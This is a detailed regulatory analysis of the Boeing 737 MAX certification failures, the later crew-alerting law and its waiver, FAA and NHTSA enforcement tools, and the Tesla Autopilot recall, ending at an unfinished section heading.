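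The evidence that a sound rule went unused is the most direct, because the panel could compare the data sheet with what Boeing had assessed. Poor disclosure helps explain why the FAA did not notice. The panel thought that if the FAA's specialists had known the details, they would probably have asked for a separate analysis, which would likely have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column.

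Still, MCAS could well have passed a test under section 25.1302 if Boeing had kept the four-second assumption and left out the other alerts. A fully informed regulator can accept a bad test, so someone writing a similar rule should worry about the guidance as much as about disclosure.

### What the investigators asked for

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a fault when they assume that pilots will respond to it immediately and correctly. This would apply to the MAX and all other airliners. The NTSB also wanted validated methods for testing such assumptions, and cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts go off together.

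A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that no method could evaluate the probability of human error with a particular design, and that ways of predicting human responses needed to improve. In 2009, an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic after a series of failure messages that did not help its crew diagnose the problem quickly.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further on timing. Its members recommended that the FAA base response times on scientific studies, and that manufacturers justify the time they assume for each failure. They also wanted the FAA to examine whether each major hazard that depends on pilot action is potentially catastrophic. The sum above leads to the same question, and the FAA can ask it without knowing exactly how often crews fail.

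### What has changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, with several provisions on human factors besides one on crew alerting. Manufacturers are to consider realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an airliner. The FAA is to train certification staff in human factors, and airline pilots with different levels of experience are to help evaluate new aircraft.

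The Act's disclosure duties fit the MAX case closely. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path or speed without a command from the pilots, and about any poor handling that software must correct to meet the rules. They must also disclose how the autopilot and automatic thrust control work and can fail, any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and the related safety assessments. These duties apply even where the FAA has delegated the findings. The duty to disclose systems that act without a pilot's command is especially useful because it applies whatever hazard class the manufacturer has chosen, and so covers systems whose failures the manufacturer has rated too low.

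In January 2024, the FAA proposed a rule to carry out these duties. Manufacturers would have to submit the information within a year of applying, or six months before they want approval if that is earlier, and report important changes within three business days. If such a rule had existed in 2016, the FAA would probably have learned that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds about a year before it approved the aircraft.

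In March 2026, more than five years after the Act, the FAA was still working on the rule and relying on temporary guidance. *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2023) expired in November 2024, and the FAA did not issue the next version until March 2025. The current version, dated 24 March 2026, advises manufacturers to identify safety critical information in their certification plans, but it does not have the force of law.

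The FAA did finalize a broader rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September. It makes the requirements for safety analysis more consistent across an aircraft's systems and limits the risk from hidden failures, which nobody detects until something else goes wrong. The rule was very late. Europe had adopted some of the same changes in 2003, and the panel had urged the FAA to hurry.

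The rule does less about pilots. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, and none is from 2019. In the closest one, from 2014, the NTSB asked for guidance to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA put that guidance in a new advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1B. A regulator can use it to challenge the response time a manufacturer assumes, but asking for a justification does not provide a validated way to test that time.

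Specialists continued to treat the problem as unsolved. A General Aviation Manufacturers Association working group reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes, and the twelve topics in GAMA (2023) include assumptions about crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots. In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, George Mason University engineers Sherry and Bashatah (2025) argued for new standards as the operator's role in many kinds of system is increasingly limited to intervening.

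### What a sound test needs

A sound test should begin with the component failure. For MCAS, that means feeding a false angle-of-attack reading into the simulated aircraft and reproducing all the effects, including the stick shaker, the conflicting displays, the loss of automatic thrust control and the repeated MCAS activations. Timing should start when the fault begins to affect the aircraft. If it starts when the pilot recognizes the fault, the test omits the time taken to recognize it, which may be the longest part of the response.

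The pilots in a test should resemble those who will fly the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots did. US airline pilots generally need 1,500 hours of experience, but some other countries let copilots start with a commercial licence. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the previous 737, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to the MAX. A test should include less experienced pilots like these, pair them as an airline would, and report the results of the slowest crews as well as the average.

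Surprise is the hardest condition to create, because pilots expect trouble in a simulator. The company could recruit crews for what appears to be a routine exercise, let them fly uneventfully for a while, and then introduce the fault when they are busy with something else. Each crew can be tested this way only once, because it will be ready the next time. Pilots will probably still be more alert than on an ordinary flight, so the company should assume that real responses will be slower and add a margin to the measured times.

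The test should also cover crews who do not respond as the designers expect. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the crew trims back only 1 degree before it activates again. The stabiliser is then 2.5 − 1 + 2.5 = 4 degrees out of position, well beyond what a single activation could cause. The forces needed to move the controls matter too. When the panel tried Boeing's engineering simulator, the hand wheel did not reproduce the forces in the real aircraft, so a pilot could not have learned from the simulator how hard the wheel is to turn at high speed.

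Even a test like this would need far too many crews to show that pilots can be relied on to prevent a catastrophe from a fairly common fault. The panel advised removing a hazard through design where possible, then adding protective features and warnings, and only then relying on the pilots' response. Boeing's own instructions for safe design required much the same. For MCAS, software that compared the two sensors already on the aircraft could have detected the false reading and kept the stabiliser still.

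## Applying a new requirement to an old design

After the crashes, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS depend on both angle-of-attack sensors. The cockpit alerts that had confused the crews stayed largely the same, because US rules let a new version of an old aircraft meet some of its predecessor's requirements instead of current ones.

### When a new version may keep old rules

Manufacturers often modify an approved airliner instead of designing a new one. The modified airliner, called a derivative, usually needs only an amendment to the existing type certificate, and the regulator has to decide which version of each rule applies to it. If only the old rules applied, a derivative of a 1967 design could avoid half a century of safety improvements. But a manufacturer required to meet every current rule might have to redesign parts that have worked well for decades, or might keep selling the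 old model instead.

The FAA's present approach dates from June 2000. Its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* described a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more repeated changes to old ones. The agency wanted each significant change to meet the latest standards as far as practicable.

The changed product rule, section 21.101 of the Code of Federal Regulations, carries this out. By default, the change and every area it affects must meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies for approval of the change, according to eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*. The table shows how a manufacturer can come to be held to newer or older rules.

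| Question | What follows | Answer for the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Is the change so extensive that the FAA would have to check almost the whole design again? | If yes, the aircraft needs a new type certificate | No |
| Is the change significant? | If no, older rules may apply | Yes, because of the new engines |
| Does the change affect this part of the aircraft? | If no, older rules may apply to that part | Yes for several parts, including the engines and spoilers |
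| Would meeting the current rule add materially to safety, and is it practical? | If either answer is no, the older rule may apply | For parts of the alerting rule, Boeing argued that it was impractical |

When the FAA judges whether a change is significant, it must also consider earlier changes, so a manufacturer can't easily escape the current rules by splitting a large change into small ones. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval. A manufacturer also can't use a version of a rule older than the one already in the type certificate.

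Under FAA guidance quoted in The Seattle Times' *Boeing pushed FAA to relax 737 MAX certification requirements for crew alerts*, compliance is "impractical" only when a design already comes close to meeting the rule and full compliance would cost a lot more for a very small gain in safety. The manufacturer supplies the predictions of both the cost and the safety gain.

### How the 737 kept its alerts

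Boeing applied for approval of the MAX on 28 June 2012, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). That was about 17 months after the FAA's new alerting rule, section 25.1322, took effect, so the rule applied by default.

Boeing's other airliners have a system called EICAS, which shows ranked, colour-coded messages on a central screen to identify exactly what has failed. AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* (2022) describes the 737's older arrangement, in which warning lights come on at the top of the instrument panel and pilots then work out the details from clusters of switches, dials and lights overhead. Boeing considered EICAS for the MAX but dropped it because of "the overall cost", according to an ethics complaint by Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer.

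Boeing then had to persuade the FAA that full compliance was impractical. The Seattle Times obtained the relevant parts of its submission, which made four main points:

- The 737 had flown 321 million hours by 2011, almost all of them safely.
- Alerts had played a part in three fatal 737 crashes between 2002 and 2011, but Boeing had fixed the specific problem after each one.
- Airlines would fly the MAX alongside older 737s for many years, and pilots who moved between them would be less confused if the alerts were the same.
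- Full compliance would cost more than $10 billion, including new training and documents for a system that 75,000 pilots used.

The FAA accepted the argument in April 2014 and agreed not to apply four clauses of the rule to the MAX. One of those clauses requires a way to suppress false alerts. On both accident flights the captain's stick shaker ran almost from takeoff, and the crew had no switch to stop it.

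Boeing asked for an exception under the changed product rule, which involves no public notice, so outsiders had no chance to object. If it had asked for an exemption, the FAA would have had to publish the request and invite comments.

### Whether compliance was really impractical

The $10 billion figure was central to Boeing's case. Manufacturers had earlier estimated that the same alerting rule would cost an average of $0.7 million for each new design. Part of that gap is real, since a new design can include the alerts from the start and has no existing pilots to retrain. An FAA safety engineer who spoke to The Seattle Times criticized the 737's old technology but called Boeing's argument "not a totally invalid" one.

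The result depends heavily on whether the cost estimate was right. Suppose that preventing one death is worth $9 million (an assumed figure). At $10 billion, the new alerts would have to prevent about 1,100 deaths to justify their cost. The three crashes in Boeing's submission killed 218 people in ten years. Even if better alerts would have prevented all three, preventing 1,100 deaths at that rate would take about 50 years. If the true cost were $2 billion, the alerts would need to prevent about 220 deaths, almost the same number as died in the three crashes.

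In March 2022, MITRE, a non-profit engineering organisation that works for government agencies, reviewed the exception on the FAA's behalf. According to AviationPros, MITRE thought the estimated $10 billion could have paid for developing an entire new airplane, and that the FAA had no effective way to evaluate the estimate. MITRE also rejected the argument based on past fixes, because Boeing had patched the old system after each crash while already installing better systems on its other aircraft. The FAA never made two of the three patches compulsory for older aircraft, so not every 737 received them.

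MITRE went further and called the exception "a critical link" in the events that led to the MAX crashes. It argued that a new alerting system would have required simulator training anyway, so Boeing would have had no reason to play down MCAS to avoid that training. If Boeing had been open about MCAS, someone might have noticed that it relied on a single sensor. This is plausible, but each step is a guess about what people would have done. The more direct link, a false alert that the crew could not silence, doesn't depend on these guesses.

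Congress has since weakened the commercial incentive. The U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* bars a manufacturer from offering buyers rebates tied to the amount of pilot training until the FAA has decided how much training the aircraft needs.

The 2020 Act also made the FAA commission a study of two wider reforms, which would have required completely new certification after an aircraft type reached a certain age and formal, public documentation of every exception. MITRE opposed both. It found no evidence that derivatives had been less safe than new designs, and estimated that a completely new certification would cost about $750 million for each derivative. Publishing exceptions would have required only six more FAA employees, but MITRE could not identify any safety benefit. That seems too pessimistic, because the public learned of the 2014 exception from a newspaper after 346 people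 had died, and rival manufacturers, pilots' unions or foreign regulators might have questioned the $10 billion if they had seen it earlier.

The matter is still open. In July 2026, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommended that the FAA revise its definition of "impractical" and explain how it would handle public notice and comment on such exceptions.

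### The deadline and the dispute

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without an advanced alerting system after 27 December 2022. Only Congress could move this deadline. According to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, few people expected the requirement to affect the two versions of Boeing's 737 MAX still awaiting certification, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10. But the FAA was now examining Boeing's work much more closely, partly because the same Act required it to. By June 2022, the FAA had told Boeing that it probably would not finish certifying the MAX 10 that year.

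Boeing argued for one common cockpit across the 737 MAX family. Al Madar, a Boeing safety manager, said different warning systems would introduce a new risk when pilots moved between MAX versions. A different cockpit would also mean separate training, higher costs for airlines and perhaps lost sales to Airbus. Mike Delaney, the company's chief aerospace safety officer, saw no value in changing the 737. Boeing added that Congress had meant the requirement for future aircraft.

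The Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots, disagreed. Godlewski reported in *Pilots Union Opposes Boeing 737 MAX Exemption* that the union thought modern alerts would reduce "startle-effect and confusion" during a malfunction. The union rejected the idea that the new system would confuse pilots and pointed to the two crashes.

Boeing's argument has some merit, because habits from one cockpit can lead to mistakes in another. But it would justify keeping the old system forever. Boeing had used it to make the MAX match the previous 737, and then to make the MAX 10 match the MAX 8. With each new version, more pilots learn the old alerts, which strengthens the case for keeping them. Simulator trials with pilots who regularly switch cockpits could measure the risk, and a regulator should ask for them before accepting commonality as a safety argument.

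In March 2022, Ewbank, who had by then left Boeing, and Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA engineer, sent a Senate committee a technical proposal for a middle option. This smaller upgrade would have provided less than EICAS but just enough to meet the current rule. Boeing would still have had to design, test and certify it.

The FAA did not take a public position. A spokesperson told reporters that the wording of the law limited what the agency could do, while Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative Peter DeFazio, who led the relevant committees, both wanted its technical advice.

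In December 2022, congressional leaders attached a waiver of the deadline to a government spending bill. Claims Journal reported that some aviation unions had warned of job losses if the deadline stayed. DeFazio, the families of crash victims and Chesley "Sully" Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, opposed lifting it. Cantwell had rejected an earlier version without conditions and added a requirement to retrofit MAX aircraft already in service. Boeing supported those terms.

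### What Congress changed

Section 116 of the 2020 Act contained the original ban. Two years later, Congress created section 44744 of title 49 of the U.S. Code as part of the deal.

| | 2020 Act | Section 44744, added in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the ban on older alerting systems | 27 December 2022 | The same date |
| Aircraft that escape it | Those the FAA certifies before the deadline | Those whose makers applied before 27 December 2020 |
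| MAX 7 and MAX 10 | Need an advanced system if the FAA misses the deadline | May keep the older system, with improvements |
| MAX aircraft already in service | No new alerts required | Must get the improvements |
| Cost of the improvements | Not applicable | Boeing pays |

On aircraft that the ban covers, the system must distinguish among warnings, cautions and advisories. It must also help the crew decide what to do first and respond to failures.

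A cut-off by application date is fairer to a manufacturer than one by approval date, because the manufacturer knows from the start what it has to build. It also prevents a regulator's delays from accidentally changing the requirements. But it lets a project stay on old rules for as long as it takes. The changed product rule limits this by letting an application for an airliner lapse after five years. A manufacturer that extends the application has to choose a new application date no more than five years before approval. For an aircraft approved in October 2026, that date would be October 2021 or later, which is after Congress's cut-off. However, Section 44744 uses the date the manufacturer "submitted" its application, so an extension presumably does not end the exemption. A similar clause would be clearer if it specified which of the two dates applies.

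Instead of a full alerting system, Congress required every MAX to have a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts. The FAA may accept equivalent changes.

### How the two features would help a crew

The 737 has one angle-of-attack vane on each side of the nose. If the left vane reads 64 degrees and the right one 5 (invented figures, with a gap close to that on the Ethiopian flight), a computer can detect that one is wrong but not which. With a synthetic source, the aircraft calculates a third value from other data. If that value is 6 degrees, the left vane is clearly faulty, and the aircraft's systems can ignore it.

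Angle-of-attack data affects much more than MCAS. EASA found that successive versions of the 737 had come to depend on it more and more, and that independent computers processed the signals from each side. One bad vane therefore set off many alerts at once on both accident flights. With a working third source, the crews would probably have faced far fewer alerts, or none.

The shut-off is for false alerts that still occur. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew had the stick shaker, spoken "DON'T SINK" warnings and a loud clacker for excessive speed. A pilot who determines that the stall warning is false can switch it off and concentrate on flying. A pilot could also mistakenly silence a real warning, so crews will need training to tell the difference. The third source should also reduce how often pilots face that decision.

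European and Canadian regulators pressed Boeing for both features. After the crashes, EASA tested the 737's procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator and found that the workload on crews was excessive. EASA and Transport Canada then approved a stopgap in which a pilot pulls a circuit breaker to stop the stick shaker. According to Aviation Week, the FAA did not support this, because a pilot who is looking for a circuit breaker is not flying or monitoring the aircraft. Both positions are reasonable, and a dedicated switch settles the disagreement because it lets a pilot stop the stick shaker without looking for a circuit breaker.

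EASA considered the modified MAX safe without the third source, so it did not make it a condition for lifting the grounding. Instead, it got Boeing to agree to develop the system for the MAX 10 and then fit it to aircraft already in service. Boeing needed EASA's approval to sell the MAX 10 in Europe, so the agency had a way to hold Boeing to the promise. EASA also obtained a full human factors assessment of the alerting system, due within 12 months of the MAX's return, and a programme to monitor how crews coped with it.

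### From the law to the aircraft

Both of the law's deadlines run from the day the FAA certifies the MAX 10. One year after that day, the FAA may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to a new MAX without the improvements. Every aircraft needs this certificate before it can fly passengers. Three years after the MAX 10's certification, nobody may operate a MAX without the improvements.

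FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (December 2025) set out four tasks for the agency: evaluate the improvements on the MAX 10, evaluate them on the other versions, make sure Boeing sent airlines the instructions in time, and check that US airlines finished the work. The plan does not mention an airworthiness directive, and FAA may not need one, since the statute itself bans the flights. FAA's notice to airlines, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, told them to expect instructions for the new hardware, including a cockpit panel, after the MAX 10's approval.

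The MAX 7 came first. The FAA (2026) certified it on 3 August with changes to its flight-control software, alerts and engine anti-ice system.

That same month, Boeing told airlines about a fault in a recent software update. If pilots abandoned a landing and then changed the programmed flight path, automatic control of the aircraft's vertical path could become unavailable on the next approach. AVweb's *FAA Delays 737 MAX 10 Certification Over Software Issue* reported that the fault added to pilots' work at a critical time, and that the FAA would not approve the MAX 10 until it had resolved the matter. According to American Machinist's *Boeing 737 MAX Faces a New Software Issue*, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had not yet concluded whether the fault was "a safety-of-flight issue or not".

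*FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 5 October that the FAA had found that pilots remain in control when the problem occurs. This reasoning again relies on the crew, but a function that stops working is usually easier to handle than one that moves the controls by itself, as MCAS did.

The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. AVweb described it as the first commercial aircraft to meet the full requirements of the 2020 Act, which is true only of the Act as amended, because the original would have required a different alerting system. Foreign regulators had not yet approved it. In early December, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reported that Transport Canada expected to finish its review in early 2027 and that EASA was also in the final stages.

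The deadlines are therefore 20 October 2027 for newly built aircraft and 20 October 2029 for the whole MAX fleet. When Congress passed the amendment, Boeing expected certification in late 2023 or early 2024, which would have put the retrofit deadline in late 2026 or early 2027. Every delay to the MAX 10 also delayed improvements to aircraft that were already carrying passengers, and if Boeing had cancelled the MAX 10, the deadlines would never have taken effect. Unmodified MAX aircraft may now fly until almost 11 years after the Lion Air crash. Congress could have avoided this by requiring the retrofit within three years of certification or by the end of 2027, whichever came first.

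### The anti-ice request

Boeing had less success when it asked the FAA for a temporary exemption so that it could certify the MAX 7 before it had a permanent fix for the engine anti-ice system. The system, used across the MAX family, could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Crews of the MAXs already flying had to remember to switch it off in dry air.

In January 2024, a panel blew off a MAX 9 in flight. Later that month, Senator Tammy Duckworth (2024) wrote to the FAA about the MAX 7 and noted that both MAX variants the agency had certified had been grounded. Boeing withdrew its request at the end of January, and the FAA certified the MAX 7 two and a half years later with a redesigned system.

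The anti-ice system was a single component that Boeing could redesign without retraining pilots, whereas the alerting system was spread across the cockpit. It probably also mattered that Boeing made the anti-ice request in public, when people were paying attention, but had obtained the 2014 alerting exception in private. By the time Congress debated the alerts, every MAX in service already had the older system, which became Boeing's best argument for keeping it.

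### Who gave up what

Boeing kept its cockpit design and its two new models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In return it has to pay for the retrofit, though it had already promised EASA that it would fit the third source to existing aircraft. Aviation Week wrote that the law had "all but codified" upgrades that many people expected anyway. Congress added a legal deadline for the upgrades, a ban on flying without them and a clear rule on who pays. Congress gave up the requirement that those models help crews identify and rank failures of every kind.

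One way to judge the exchange is to apply the two features to the five fatal 737 crashes in which alerts played a part.

| Crash | What went wrong with the alerts | Would the two features have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Helios, 2005 | The same horn signalled lost cabin pressure and a wrong takeoff setting | No |
| Aeroflot-Nord, 2008 | A "BANK ANGLE" alert did not indicate which way to roll | No |
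| Turkish Airlines, 2009 | The crew noticed a visual low-speed alert too late, after a faulty altimeter had cut the thrust | No |
| Lion Air, 2018 | A bad angle-of-attack reading set off many alerts at once | Yes |
| Ethiopian Airlines, 2019 | The same | Yes |

Boeing has since designed a separate fix for each of the first three. The pattern is still a poor sign for the next unfamiliar fault, because the two features address only bad angle-of-attack data and two kinds of false alert. A MAX crew facing several electrical failures, for example, will still have to work out what happened from lights and switches.

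However, the original law would have left every MAX 8 and MAX 9 in service unchanged, and a modern alerting system that receives false data can still display false warnings. If the 2018 and 2019 failures recurred, the two features on the whole fleet would probably protect more passengers than a full alerting system on two new models. They are a weak substitute, though, for a system meant to help with unknown faults. The exchange applies only to applications from before 27 December 2020, so any new version of the 737 that Boeing applies to certify will need the full system.

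## Enforcing after sale when the manufacturer resists

Congress set the deadline for improving the alerts on MAX aircraft already in service. More often, the regulator has to make a manufacturer change a product already in use, and the manufacturer may deny that anything is wrong. The FAA can keep an aircraft grounded during the dispute, but NHTSA usually has to win it, or get the manufacturer to give in, while the cars stay on the road.

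### What the FAA can do

The FAA's measures run roughly from mild to severe.

| Measure | What the FAA has to show | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness directive | An unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years |
| Fine | A violation of a particular rule | Often more than a year |
| Withdrawal of delegation | Very little, because the law lets the FAA take back delegated authority for any reason it considers appropriate | At once |
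| Production limit | That the factory's quality system does not justify building more | At once |
| Grounding | An emergency that calls for immediate action | Hours or days |

A directive protects aircraft only once the fix it requires is installed. On some MAX engines, a device that protects the engine after a bird strike can let smoke into the aircraft. An FAA review board agreed in November 2024 that Boeing should develop a software update, which a directive would make compulsory. FOD News reported that the update would not reach the roughly 612 MAX 8 and MAX 9 aircraft registered in the United States until mid-2028, nearly five years after the first incident. Until then, safety depends partly on the crew, but a government audit found that training simulators did not adequately reproduce the smoke, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

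Fines are small compared with an aircraft maker's revenue. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations and for interfering with the independence of safety staff. Boeing's revenue in 2024 was about $66.5 billion, so it took in the amount of the proposed fine about every 25 minutes.

### What NHTSA can do

| Measure | What NHTSA has to show | How fast it works |
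|---|---|---|
| Information request | Only that it is investigating | Weeks, plus any extension |
| Investigation | Reports that suggest a defect | Months or years |
| Recall | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk, or a failure to meet a standard | Days if the manufacturer agrees, possibly years if it does not |
| Fine | A violation, such as a late or incomplete answer | Depends on whether the company contests it |
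| Court order | Enough evidence to persuade a federal judge | Usually the slowest |

A NHTSA investigation normally begins as a preliminary evaluation. If the evidence warrants it, the agency upgrades the investigation to an engineering analysis, after which it either closes the case or seeks a recall. Manufacturers file most recalls themselves, often after NHTSA has told them its view. If a manufacturer refuses and NHTSA orders a recall after a public hearing, the manufacturer can make the agency prove the defect in court.

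The daily fines are low. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, warned of fines of up to $27,168 per violation per day for failing to answer properly, with a maximum of about $135.8 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, a single violation would take about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to reach the maximum.

Investigations can also end without settling whether a defect exists. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation, opened in 2022, of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had seen little hazard to drivers (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). NHTSA stated in the closing document that closing the evaluation did not rule out a defect, and it reserved the right to act later.

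### The directive that relied on pilots

Nine days after the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told crews to use the cutout switches. The FAA (2020) later described the directive as an interim action and said it had also told Boeing to address the flight-control software. The directive did not mention MCAS, and the House Transportation Committee examined that omission in its report.

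Airlines can add a page to a flight manual within days, but new flight-control software takes months, so a procedure was the only fix that could be made quickly. The FAA could also have grounded the aircraft until the software was ready, so it had to decide whether pilots could manage the fault in the meantime.

Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reported that on 3 December, FAA staff projected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nothing changed, assuming a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA had also concluded that 99 of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). Like Boeing's four seconds, this was an assumption about how crews would react. If 10 crews in 100 failed instead of 1, the same fault would cause ten times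 as many crashes.

The estimate, though alarming, was probably too low. It works out to one crash every 2.9 years for 4,800 aircraft. Fewer than 400 were in service by March 2019, and at the same rate per aircraft, a fleet that size would have had a crash about every 35 years. The actual fleet had two in less than five months. The rate per aircraft implied by the estimate was somewhat higher than this calculation assumes, because the FAA's projected fleet would have taken years to reach 4,800, but a second crash so soon would still have been very unlikely.

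The estimate became public a year later, when Representative Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX immediately. DeFazio said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator after both crashes, agreed that the risk was unacceptable but defended the decision. According to Aerospace America, the agency had believed the emergency directive was sufficient.

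That defence has some force, because regulators often let aircraft fly with a known fault while the manufacturer works on a fix, and the directive did reduce the risk if crews followed it. But the FAA had no realistic test showing that ordinary airline crews could follow it.

### The grounding and the conditions for return

China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019, and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA, however, first wanted evidence linking the two accidents. It received satellite tracking data on 11 March and finished analysing it early on 13 March. That day, wreckage also showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS could activate, and the FAA grounded the fleet.

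A later government audit of emails from those days found that the raw data had been hard to compare with the detailed Lion Air record, and that officials were also hearing that the aircraft's configuration might rule out MCAS (Airlinerwatch, 2023). So the FAA had real reasons to be unsure. The Chinese and European authorities had no better data, but they treated two similar crashes of a new model as enough to ground it. Their approach seems better for a decision that a regulator can reverse within days if the evidence points to a different cause.

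The auditors recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as grounding aircraft and revise its method for estimating risk, according to HSToday. A National Academies panel also criticized that method, saying that staff lacked training and that outsiders had difficulty obtaining the guidance (Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*).

Before the MAX could return, the FAA required Boeing to resolve seven issues:

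- MCAS had to use both angle-of-attack sensors.
- It could activate only once for each high angle of attack.
- It had to leave pilots enough control to raise the nose by pulling on the column.
- Crews needed better procedures and training for unwanted stabiliser movement and false sensor readings.
- The alert that the two sensors disagreed had to work on every MAX. It had worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display.
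- After any foreseeable stabiliser failure, safe flight could not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.
- Repair instructions had to catch a wrongly calibrated sensor, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it flew again.

The sixth condition reversed the reasoning behind the 2018 directive. Boeing met it with software that compares the two flight-control computers and shuts down a false command. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the work and delegated none of the findings on the MCAS changes to Boeing. It lifted the grounding after 20 months, in November 2020.

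### Limiting what Boeing may build and sign

The FAA took its other severe measures because of factory quality problems rather than cockpit design, but they show how much pressure it can put on a manufacturer. After a panel blew off a MAX 9 in January 2024, the agency limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

Assuming each aircraft brings in $50 million, those four extra aircraft are worth $200 million a month, more than 60 times the fine the FAA had proposed a month earlier. The regulator can also easily adjust the cap to reward improvement. But the cap limits output only if the company could otherwise build more. Boeing did not reach 38 a month until 2025, so for the first year the cap restricted its plans more than its output.

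The FAA had also taken back some of the authority it had delegated to Boeing, whose employees used to issue the airworthiness certificates for new aircraft. The agency stopped this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, alternating weeks with the FAA. It restored the authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft on 17 July 2026, citing eight months of data showing consistent production quality (FAA, 2026).

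Alternating weeks was clever because it let the FAA compare its own inspections with Boeing's. But someone still has to inspect every aircraft when delegation is withdrawn, and for more than six years FAA staff did work on the MAX that Boeing had previously paid its own employees to do.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must supervise it at all times. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after 11 incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer had hit stationary emergency vehicles or the scenes around them. It upgraded the investigation in June 2022, and Tesla filed recall 23V-838 in December 2023, 28 months after the investigation opened.

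The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla with Autosteer in the United States. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that, in certain circumstances, "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The form has a field for any federal safety standard the vehicles failed to meet, and Tesla listed none. NHTSA therefore had to rely on the general duty to remedy a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

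NHTSA's evidence came from 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts 467 of them into three types. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. In 145, the car lost grip, for example on a wet road. In the other 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering unknowingly, while the cruise control stayed on.

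For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The time was at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was at least 10. A car at 100 km/h travels about twice as far in 5 seconds as the federal brake standard allows for stopping from that speed. Yet in 82 percent of the crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks of driver engagement.

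NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an outlier. Autopilot switched off its steering if the driver adjusted the wheel, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems the agency tested paused and then resumed. NHTSA concluded that a weak system for keeping drivers engaged, combined with automation that worked in many places, had left a "critical safety gap".

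Tesla filed the recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It usually responds that it repeatedly tells drivers they are responsible. Under US law, those warnings do not settle whether a defect exists. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that failures from foreseeable abuse by owners can count towards a defect. When NHTSA upgraded the Autopilot investigation, it likewise stated that misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", as The Drive reported.

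A better objection is that NHTSA had no reliable crash rate. Its review could show that drivers in these crashes were inattentive, but not that Autopilot drivers crash more often per mile than others. The agency acknowledged this uncertainty and attributed it to gaps in Tesla's data. Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. NHTSA instead based its finding on the pattern in these crashes, which is good evidence that the driver checks were failing, whatever the total number of crashes.

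### Whether the remedy worked

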